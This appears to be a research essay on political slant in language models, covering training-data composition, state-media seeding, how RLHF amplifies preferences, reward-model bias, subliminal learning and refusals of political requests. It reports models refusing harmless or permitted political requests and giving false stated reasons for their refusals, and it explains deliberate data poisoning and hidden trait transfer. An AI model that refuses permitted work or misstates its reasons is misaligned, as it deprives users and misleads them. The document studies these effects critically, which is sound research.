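*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides independent evidence on recent models. In September 2026, Chupilkin tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine. In one pair, one statement blames the war on NATO's expansion and the other blames it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. The models rated their agreement with each statement ten times in each of 112 languages. Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from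 the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100.

On balance, the answers favored Ukraine in every language, but by different margins. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin then matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages drew relatively pro-Russian answers tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

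Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be responsible, but he didn't trace any text, and his ranking doesn't fit that idea well. If Russian state media were the main cause, Russian should have the most pro-Russian balance, but it is well behind Sango. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model that understands a language poorly may give middling ratings to everything. That would pull its balance towards zero, which looks like sympathy for Russia on this scale. Software also produced and checked the translations, so some statements may not mean quite the same thing in every language. The study does show that large differences between languages persist in the models of late 2026.

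### Removing text instead of adding it

A government can also change the mix by deleting documents it dislikes. In the dock strike example, 2,000 of the 5,000 documents, or 40%, used the port company's framing. If the town's authorities took half of the other 3,000 offline, the company's share would rise to 2,000 out of 3,500, or 57%, without anyone writing anything new. The company would have to publish 2,000 new pages to get the same result. A reader who searched the remaining documents for propaganda would find nothing wrong with any of them.

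Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt looked for this effect in seven American models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025). They use the term "censorship bias" for what a model picks up from the text that remains after censors delete material or writers censor themselves.

Comparing a model's answers in simplified and traditional Chinese avoids the main weakness of comparing its answers in Chinese and English, where a difference could come from a poor translation of the question. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the internet is freer, mostly use traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script with the same words and grammar, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so the model receives different input.

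The team asked each model to "tell me about" 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, ten times in each script. As a control, they asked about 491 ordinary nouns. They were looking for differences like the one between two of ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The answer in simplified characters described their festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while the answer in traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide.

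Across all the questions, the results were less clear. The researchers used four measures: how often a model refused to answer, how opinionated its answers were, how closely they resembled censored text, and which adjectives they associated with each subject. To measure resemblance to censored text, the researchers trained a classifier to tell articles in Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. When tested on news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*, it sorted 91% correctly. With questions in Chinese, six of the seven models showed a significant difference in refusals, four in opinion, four in resemblance to censored text and three in adjectives.

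Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model showed some censorship bias, but they define bias loosely. They counted any difference in refusals between simplified and traditional characters as evidence, and the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times against 7,850), the opposite of what censored training text would suggest. Some differences also appeared for the ordinary nouns, which censors have no reason to target. Excluding refusals leaves eleven positive results. Six of these, spread over five models, did not also appear for the nouns. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled many answers in traditional characters as censored and almost none in simplified characters, which is also the reverse of the expected pattern.

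That is moderate evidence for an effect in some models. The researchers point out that cultural differences between the regions, or different amounts of text in each script, could also play a part. Evidence from a simpler kind of model is firmer because researchers knew exactly what text each model was trained on. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, Yang and Roberts found in 2021 that word associations learned from Baidu Baike differed sharply from those learned from Chinese Wikipedia on subjects that the Communist Party censors.

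Deletion and promotion probably work together in China. When censors remove criticism, the official wording makes up a larger share of what is left. The Llama experiment can't completely separate the two effects because nobody has an uncensored Chinese web to compare with.

### Where state media make up more of the web

Even the Chinese state has to compete with a great deal of other text in Chinese, but governments of smaller countries may face less competition in their own languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counted pages from state media outlets in FineWeb-2, a public multilingual corpus, and found them concentrated in languages with little text online.

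| Language | State media's share of web pages | Part of that share from outlets without editorial independence |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | not given |
| Chinese | 0.2% | not given |

A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda. Norway's comes entirely from independent public broadcasters. The Uyghur figure doesn't measure Beijing's influence alone, because the dataset covers every government's outlets. Its labels have classed the American government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled since 2025.

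The 0.2% for Chinese covers only pages on the outlets' own websites, while the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found includes matching text on other sites. Only about an eighth of their matches in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and an eighth of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the corpora and lists of outlets differ, but it suggests that counts by website can miss most of a government's text.

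State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 web crawls because English has so much other text. However, the share of those state media pages that came from outlets without editorial independence grew from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, as many private news publishers have done. A government that wants readers more than revenue has little reason to block crawlers.

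State media can also affect an answer without entering the training data, if a chatbot finds them in a web search. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. Four models answered after reading state media articles retrieved by the researchers' search system. When the search for a question in a country's language returned only that country's outlets, the models' answers moved towards its claims, so the answers in different languages differed more.

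English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners, had a stronger effect than domestic ones. The study did not establish whether those articles are more one-sided or models are more easily influenced in English. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but less consistent with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave them only state media, whereas a real search would usually return other sources too.

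### Seeding the web on purpose

Most of the influence described so far appears to be accidental, but the findings give governments a reason to try it deliberately. Waight and colleagues expect an institution, whether or not it is a propaganda office, to influence models most when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and that few other countries use. In a smaller test on national vaccine schedules, the team found signs that public health communication can influence models in the same way.

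The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages. The sites attract few human visitors, so some researchers suspect that they exist mainly to supply text to chatbots. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. It concluded that the network had influenced them.

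The test alone doesn't show that the network influenced the chatbots' answers. The network mostly copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from the original source. To show that the network made a difference, a researcher would need to find chatbots citing its pages, or compare models trained with and without them.

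For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues checked four chatbots for such citations. In this small audit, 8% of answers referred to the network's sites and 5% repeated disinformation. The references appeared mainly when the question was about a claim that few reliable sources had covered. The researchers call these gaps in coverage "data voids" and argue that they, more than any successful manipulation of the models, explain why chatbots cite the network.

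The arithmetic of the dock strike supports their emphasis on gaps. If the port company plants 2,000 pages on a subject with 5,000 existing documents, the share of documents with its framing rises from 40% to 57%. On a subject with 500,000 documents, the same 2,000 pages would raise it to only 40.2%. The war in Ukraine as a whole has far more coverage than any network of copied articles could outweigh. A rumour about one Ukrainian village is more like the dock strike, especially if somebody asks about it in a language with few news sites. A gap in coverage doesn't rule out manipulation, though, because an outsider who understood this arithmetic would choose to write about such subjects.

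## What does alignment tuning add, and what does it hide?

After pretraining on the reweighted corpus, the invented chatbot uses framing A ("the strike that cost the town its port") in 55% of its answers and framing B ("the strike over the unsafe cranes") in the other 45%. Alignment tuning then shifts these shares again, and can shift them much further than the reweighting did, even if the people who rate the answers hardly care about the strike.

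### From choices to scores

In RLHF, the reward model learns from raters' choices to give any answer a score. It is usually a copy of a language model with the last part replaced, so that it produces a single number instead of the next word. Developers normally assume that the chance of a rater picking B over A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

chance of picking B = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = score of B − score of A

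Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability this formula gives to the raters' actual choices. Pretraining uses the same kind of penalty, and the effect here is similar. With enough comparisons, the predicted split settles near the observed one. If raters pick B 52.5% of the time, the gap ends up at log(0.525 / 0.475), or about 0.1.

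That number doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement. A gap of 0.1 could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that two camps of almost equal size feel strongly. Disagreement is common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects that used trained raters.

### From scores to answers

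The next step tunes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If the score were the only goal, the best strategy would be to use framing B every time, because B scores higher, however slightly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is usually the model after it has learned from example answers. The goal becomes:

average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the tuned model gives. The number β sets the price of drift. The standard result is that the best possible tuned model follows this rule:

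new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With only two framings, the rule takes a few lines to derive. Let b be B's share after tuning. As b increases, the average score rises at a rate of 0.1, and the drift rises at a rate of log(b / (1 − b)) − log(0.45 / 0.55). At the best b, the first rate equals β times the second, so the new log odds of B are the old log odds plus 0.1 / β.

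With β = 0.05, this adds 2 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds of B by about 7.4. They rise from 0.82 to about 6.1, so B now appears in 86% of answers. All these numbers are invented, including β, and the result depends heavily on them:

| β | B's share if raters pick B 52.5% of the time | B's share if raters pick B 47.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 10% |
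| 0.02 | 99% | 1% |

At β = 0.05, a five-point difference among the raters raises framing B's share of answers from 10% to 86%. The raters' reason needn't have anything to do with cranes, since perhaps the answers with framing B were just a little shorter. Real tuning may not go this far, because the rule describes the end point of perfect training and developers often stop early.

### Losing the minority answer

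Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model almost never gives the answer a minority prefers. Their explanation differs from the one in the table. They mostly consider β = 1, where a model that started with both framings at 50% would reproduce the raters' split exactly. But real models don't start at 50%. In the table's first row, framing A stays ahead even when most choices favour B, because A was ahead before tuning. If the chatbot had started with A in 99% of answers and raters had picked B 90% of the time, B would still appear in only about 8% of answers after tuning. So a small β exaggerates the raters' majority, while a large β preserves the majority in the training text.

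Xiao and colleagues tested whether real models start out this lopsided by generating pairs of answers with Meta's Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the starting model gave one answer nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But a long answer has a low probability because it contains many words, and the researchers suspect that differences in length explain part of the result. Lopsided probabilities for particular texts are therefore weaker evidence than lopsided opinions would be.

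Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the ideal tuned model matches the reward model's split. Unrestricted, the bonus made OPT-1.3B write near gibberish, so they applied it only to answers to which the starting model already gave a reasonably high probability. With that change, mismatch, by their measure, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. Tuning could still suppress an unusual opinion if the starting model rarely expressed it.

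The remedy also relies on the reward model being a fair record of people's preferences. Later work gives reasons to doubt that.

### Slants in the reward model

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

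Raters with left-leaning views could explain that result, so the team also trained reward models without any human preferences. They trained three sizes of the Pythia base model on each of four sets of true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday facts. They removed the few political examples they found, which made up about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

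The left-leaning slant was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but it reversed on taxes, where right-leaning statements scored higher. A developer who trained a reward model only to recognise facts might therefore end up with one that favours pro-union statements. Fulay and colleagues checked whether true statements and left-leaning statements simply shared a style, such as fewer negations. This seemed to explain the result for only one of the four sets, and they left the cause open.

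One possible cause is the language model that the reward model was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every word in its vocabulary. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". For two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answer was a version of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

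Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original base models. They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and in a further test with the Chinese model Qwen, even 100,000 did not close the gap. The experiment shows how a slant from pretraining can survive in a component that is supposed to represent human raters, although the values involved aren't left or right in any simple sense.

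The starting model can therefore influence the tuned answers in two ways, through the old probabilities and through the reward. Christian and colleagues point out that fixing the drift penalty, as Xiao and colleagues propose, solves only half the problem. Their finding may also help explain the earlier result, since Pythia was trained on The Pile, the most left-leaning of the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined. That link is a guess, however, and it wouldn't explain the reversal on taxes.

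Some measurements don't show a left lean. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The scores were converted into a distribution of opinion and compared with the answers of 60 groups of people. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also ranked the groups in broadly similar orders, so the result wasn't specific to one model.

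At least two reward models seem to appear in both Elle's study and Fulay's, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposed statements scored higher, while Elle measured how closely a whole distribution of scores matched a group's answers. On Elle's measure, a reward model that barely distinguished between the options would look most like an evenly divided group, even if its small preferences all leaned left. The two findings may be compatible, but calling reward models left-wing oversimplifies them.

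### Following a stance through each stage

How much a slanted reward model matters depends on the tuning that uses it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3 through both main stages of alignment tuning, saving copies of the models during the process. They asked the saved copies 550 questions on eleven topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

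Most of the change came from the example answers. The team trained some copies on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and others on Alpaca, a set of model-written tasks and answers. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. The examples differed in the same way, with 72.3% of the relevant WildChat texts neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, without considering immigration policy.

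The researchers then tuned the models on two popular sets of human and automated preferences. They concluded that this stage changed stances little or not at all, but some of their figures show larger shifts. In one set of results, supportive stances on abortion rose by only 5 points with the standard RLHF algorithm, but those on climate change rose by 20, and by 27 with a simpler method.

The formula may explain why the effect was sometimes small. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took the same stance and differed in style or length. If raters never choose between two stances, the reward gap between them is close to zero, and exp(0 / β) is 1 for any β. So the team built a new dataset in which one answer in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it. Standard RLHF still hardly changed the smallest Llama's stance on immigration,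 which the team attributes to the drift penalty. Lowering β allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, had a larger effect, though it strengthened an existing stance more easily than it reversed one.

This makes the 86% in the dock strike example look like an outer limit. Training would get near it only if raters' choices tracked the framing, β were small, and training ran long enough. The example answers are probably a more common source of slant, and they can cause it without any of these conditions.

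### Inside Llama before and after tuning

A model's answers can't show whether tuning has removed a political tendency or only hidden it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) investigates this by examining the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, for which Meta publishes both the base and tuned versions.

Tam relied on a probe from her earlier work. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a probe is a simple formula that estimates some property of the text from that list. Hers is a weighted sum of the numbers, which she fitted on 190,491 tweets by members of the United States Congress to separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18 of 32, a random Republican tweet scores above a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

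She then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Some were political ("Abortion access in America should be..."), and others were about history, science or ordinary life ("The best way to cook a steak is..."). The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, with positive numbers on the Republican side. The tuned model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter as wide. The standard deviation, which uses all 84 sentences rather than only the two most extreme, also fell by more than a factor of three.

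Tuning also changed the texts. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that Donald Trump's presidency was "a disaster for the environment". It seemed to adopt whatever voice fitted the opening words. The tuned model gave a neutral description or a list of arguments in each case. The two models' advice on steak was much the same.

To find out what explained the scores, Tam broke the layer's numbers down into 32,768 "features", patterns that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. Five had recognisable political content, including progressive campaigning on abortion and guns, and attacks on Joe Biden. These five were active on some of the sentences in the base model, but on none of the 84 in the tuned model. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the features weren't very active in the base model. The Biden feature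 had responded to a single sentence, about a conservative think tank, and the abortion-and-guns feature had responded to six, including one about a healthy breakfast.

Tam then added individual features while the models were writing. When she turned up the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described their aims neutrally. Yet in her earlier work, pushing the same tuned model along the whole partisan direction had made it write partisan text. She concludes that tuning disconnected the political structure from the answers without deleting it, and that signs of a user's own politics might reconnect it.

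There is good evidence that the structure survives tuning, since the probe works on the tuned model and a strong push still produces partisan writing. It is less clear how tuning suppresses it. In the new experiments, the full partisan direction shifted the score about eight times as much as either of the two policy features Tam added, so the tuned model may just need a harder push than the base model. Tam attributes the change to RLHF, but the tuned model was also trained to follow instructions, and comparing it with the base model can't separate the effects of the two stages. The results from *Value Drifts* suggest that training on example answers could have caused much of the change.

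Tam also acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all, because she trained the probe on the tuned version. The tuned model's range may be narrower partly because it treats all sentences more alike. Only 244 features were ever active in it, compared with 706 in the base model. Even in the tuned model, the score doesn't directly measure political opinion. The texts were balanced, but their average score was 0.169, on the Republican side. About two thirds of that was a constant from the congressional tweets, and much of the rest came from a feature for formal, numbered writing, which Republicans had used more often in the sample. These results all come from one small model, first released in 2024. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their parameters are secret.

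### Do open questions make the left lean disappear?

Tam found balanced answers, but many other studies have found that chatbots lean left. She suggests that the difference comes from the tests. Many of those studies use quizzes in which the model must agree or disagree with a statement such as "The government should regulate corporations more". A model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one, and its picks may happen to match what the quiz counts as left-wing.

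Some of the evidence fits this explanation. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) used the Political Compass, a quiz of this type, and all the models it tested landed in the economically left and socially libertarian quarter. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models with German political parties and found that every model agreed more with the left-leaning ones. (It matters where such a test puts the centre. By the same study's measure, the German parliament leaned further to the right than one of the larger models, Llama 3 70B, leaned to the left in English.)

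But the lean also appears when models can write freely. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked models for US policy recommendations and used a language model to judge them. Every conversational model's recommendations were mostly left-leaning. A recommendation has to recommend something, so Tam could reply that this is another kind of forced choice. That objection is weaker against *IssueBench* (2025), which used realistic requests for help with writing. It found that all the models it tested leaned towards the positions of Democratic voters, although this result covers only 20 issues and the voter data came from volunteers on a website.

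These studies' findings also differ from Tam's on what tuning does. In her study, the base model was openly partisan in both directions and the tuned model was neutral. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, base models leaned left too, but generally less than the tuned ones. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models were further to the right and moved left with tuning.

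The format of the question probably explains some of the left lean, but it can't explain all of it. Tuning may well teach a model to drop openly partisan language while leaving, or even adding, a smaller tilt in which arguments it includes and which come first. Tam herself notes that opening an answer on abortion with rights or with risks is a choice of framing. Her sentences would clearly reveal a drop in partisan language, but a large set of writing requests is better for detecting a tilt in the arguments. For example, a chatbot asked about the dock strike could present "both sides" every time and still give the port company three arguments and the union one.

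### Slants from another model's answers

A model tuned on another model's answers can pick up political positions as well as habits of style. *Value Drifts* offers a likely example. The answers in WildChat came largely from GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral on contested subjects or decline to discuss them, and models tuned on those answers also became more neutral. OpenAI's choice about its own product thus reached models from other developers, who may have wanted only good conversations to train on.

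A developer can look for this kind of slant by reading the training examples, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a kind that reading wouldn't reveal. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although its training examples never mentioned animals.

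Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. Roughly, the numbers contain faint traces of how the teacher's parameters respond, and these traces push a student in the same direction only if its parameters are arranged the same way. A filter for political words would not catch a slant passed on this way.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters, and only if that set was neither too small nor too large. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before tuning. After tuning, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues saw no effect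 in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in several OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its tuning service works, so it's hard to know whether the same limits apply there.

These experiments used preferences for animals, trees and bands, and a political slant might not transfer as easily. The hidden route could also matter mainly when the models share a base, as when a company tunes a new version on the output of an older one. If a company trains on answers from a competitor's unrelated model, the visible opinions in those answers are a much more likely source of slant.

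## Why do models refuse political requests that no published rule forbids?

Alignment tuning also teaches a model when to refuse. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model learns whatever separates the two groups, including differences other than harm.

Suppose the tuning data for the dock strike chatbot include 40 requests that mention a picket line. In 30 of them, somebody wants help threatening strike-breakers or sabotaging a crane, so the example answer is a refusal. The other ten are harmless. If the model relied only on the words "picket line", it would learn to refuse 75% of the time. It might then refuse a union member who asks for a picket-line flyer, even though the developer wrote no rule about unions. Real models process the whole request, so threats should affect the answer much more than the mention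 of a picket line, but that mention can still make a refusal more likely. Adding 80 harmless requests that mention a picket line would lower the share of refusals among these examples to 30 in 120, or 25%.

Researchers first noticed models refusing permitted requests because of single words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", in which a programmer uses "kill" to mean stopping a program.

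An early test set, *XSTest* (2023), combines harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words with unsafe prompts for contrast. *XSTest* attributes refusals of the harmless prompts to "lexical overfitting", in which models react to the dangerous-sounding word and miss the obvious sense of the sentence. It also tested two models with system prompts that stressed safety. Both then refused more of the unsafe prompts, as intended, but also more of the safe ones.

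Whole phrases and situations can also trigger refusals. For *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the harm from harmful requests in a safety-tuning dataset. "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet", for example, became a question about opening one legally. They then tuned a version of Llama 3 that had been stripped of its refusals. It refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before tuning and all of them after tuning on the harmful requests alone. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71% of the rewrites and 45% of paraphrases that kept less of the original request.

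The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. With about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, the tuned model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, it refused 1% of the problems, although it also complied with harmful requests somewhat more often (8% against 1% on one test). Commercial chatbots don't refuse school mathematics, so the problem is more extreme in these small models. But the experiment shows how a rule against dangerous requests can make a model refuse harmless ones that resemble the examples it was trained on.

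### Refusals on political questions

Requests about protests, leaders and wars often resemble requests for incitement, harassment or propaganda, which developers have good reasons to make models refuse. If models refuse political requests because of this resemblance, their refusals should depend on details that no sensible policy would mention.

Questions about Swiss referendums fit this prediction. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Google's Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. Grok refused 50% to 73% of the longer questions in French and 22% to 27% of those in German, but under 9% in the other conditions. More context therefore made Gemini more willing to answer and Grok less willing, at least in some languages, and it seems unlikely that anyone intended either effect.

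*Poli-Bias* (2026) compares models' answers to paired versions of the same question about an international conflict. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, fully refused one version and not the other in 18.0% of pairs. Which company made a model is evidently a poor predictor of what it will refuse, since the larger of two OpenAI models refused 21.1% of the prompts and the smaller refused 0.7%.

### Criticism of ten governments

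The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests whether a country's laws against criticism predict refusals. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has no authority over other AI companies, and Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) describes it as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. That gives the Board some reason to want a striking result, but it published its prompts and much of its method.

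In March 2026, the Board gave seven prompts to ten models from six companies. Two asked for criticism, as a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a government. The last two asked the models to justify violence against the authorities or write a satirical poem about it.

The prompts covered five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or barely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, the targets were a named person, a high office, an institution and the government in general. With five repetitions, the total was 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a response.

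The researchers sent every request in English and from Australia, so none of these restrictive laws applied to them. They also switched off the cloud providers' content filters and used the same short system prompt throughout. The refusals therefore probably came from the models themselves. Users of the companies' own apps, which add other instructions and filters, may see different refusal rates.

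Software classified the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. It also counted evasive responses as refusals, such as a flyer that was supposed to be critical but contained no criticism.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board's text gives separate figures for eight of the ten models:

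| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

("Claude Sonnet 4" is the Board's shorthand. The version it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

How often a model refuses is separate from how unevenly it refuses. GPT-5.2 refused more of these requests overall than Llama 4 Maverick, so an ordinary test of excessive refusal would rate it worse. But GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of governments almost alike, while all of Llama's refusals protected the restrictive ones.

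In the Board's statistical model, which allows for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal are 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a plausible range from 2.75 to 27. The range is wide partly because the Board used only ten jurisdictions, which it chose by hand. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The gap might also change with the wording, since the Board used only one version of each prompt and the Swiss results show that a little context can matter a lot.

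The models showed no such gap on opinion requests, refusing 41% for both groups. They refused 94% of requests about violence for the permissive group and 92% for the restrictive one. So they weren't simply avoiding every difficult subject in China or Saudi Arabia.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. In 57% of those answers, the model's reasoning mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models accounted for most of this difference, partly because they rarely declined to give an opinion.

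### Why the models' own reasons are weak evidence

Many refusals came with an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. One refusal cited a ban on targeting world leaders that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But the model wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

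If the ban existed as stated, there would be no Trump or Charles flyers. The Board found similar contradictions in every model that refused a flyer, and it warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model behaved as it did.

A model produces its stated reason for refusing in the same way as the rest of the answer, by choosing likely next words. After "I can't create", a general policy is a likely continuation because refusals in the tuning data often continue that way. The model has no record of its own training to consult. The stated reason may still be a clue to what the model associates with the request, but only a comparison with other requests can show whether it describes the model's behaviour.

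The false reasons that models give for refusing also do harm. A user who believes that the chatbot won't criticise any leader has no reason to suspect a slant, and would discover it only by asking for a flyer criticising a different leader.

### Four explanations for the gap

The models may be protecting users. Criticising the king in Thailand can lead to prison, so a model that assumes the user is in Thailand might reasonably hesitate. The flyer prompt encourages that assumption because it begins by saying there is a protest in the country. Concern about risk would fit both the advice against protesting and the fact that most models refused flyers more often than poems.

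Concern for users' safety doesn't explain all the results. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkey enforces its laws against criticism too. The models also refused flyers more often than poems in free countries, where neither is dangerous. The Board didn't vary the user's location. Adding "I live in Brisbane" to the prompt would test the explanation, since refusals should become much rarer if concern for the user's safety causes them.

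Another explanation is that the models absorbed foreign laws and customs from their training text. Much of what people write about criticism of the Thai monarchy mentions lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, so a model could easily learn to connect such criticism with the crime. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers about Britain's king but refused four of five about Thailand's and all five about Cambodia's. Its reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté in almost all requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings.

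Learned obedience to insult laws is the best explanation for the refusals about monarchs, but the gap between flyers and poems counts against it as a general explanation. A satirical limerick about a king is at least as insulting as a protest flyer, so a model that obeyed these laws should refuse both. The explanation also fits Turkey poorly, unless English text connects Erdoğan more strongly with criticism than with the laws against it.

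The models might instead be following a general rule to respect local law. All six companies tell users not to break it, and a model tuned on that principle could wrongly apply Saudi law to somebody in Australia. But xAI has this rule, and its Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for criticism. Google's terms cover both of its models, yet one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and the other refused none. The rule may contribute to some refusals, but it doesn't cause them by itself.

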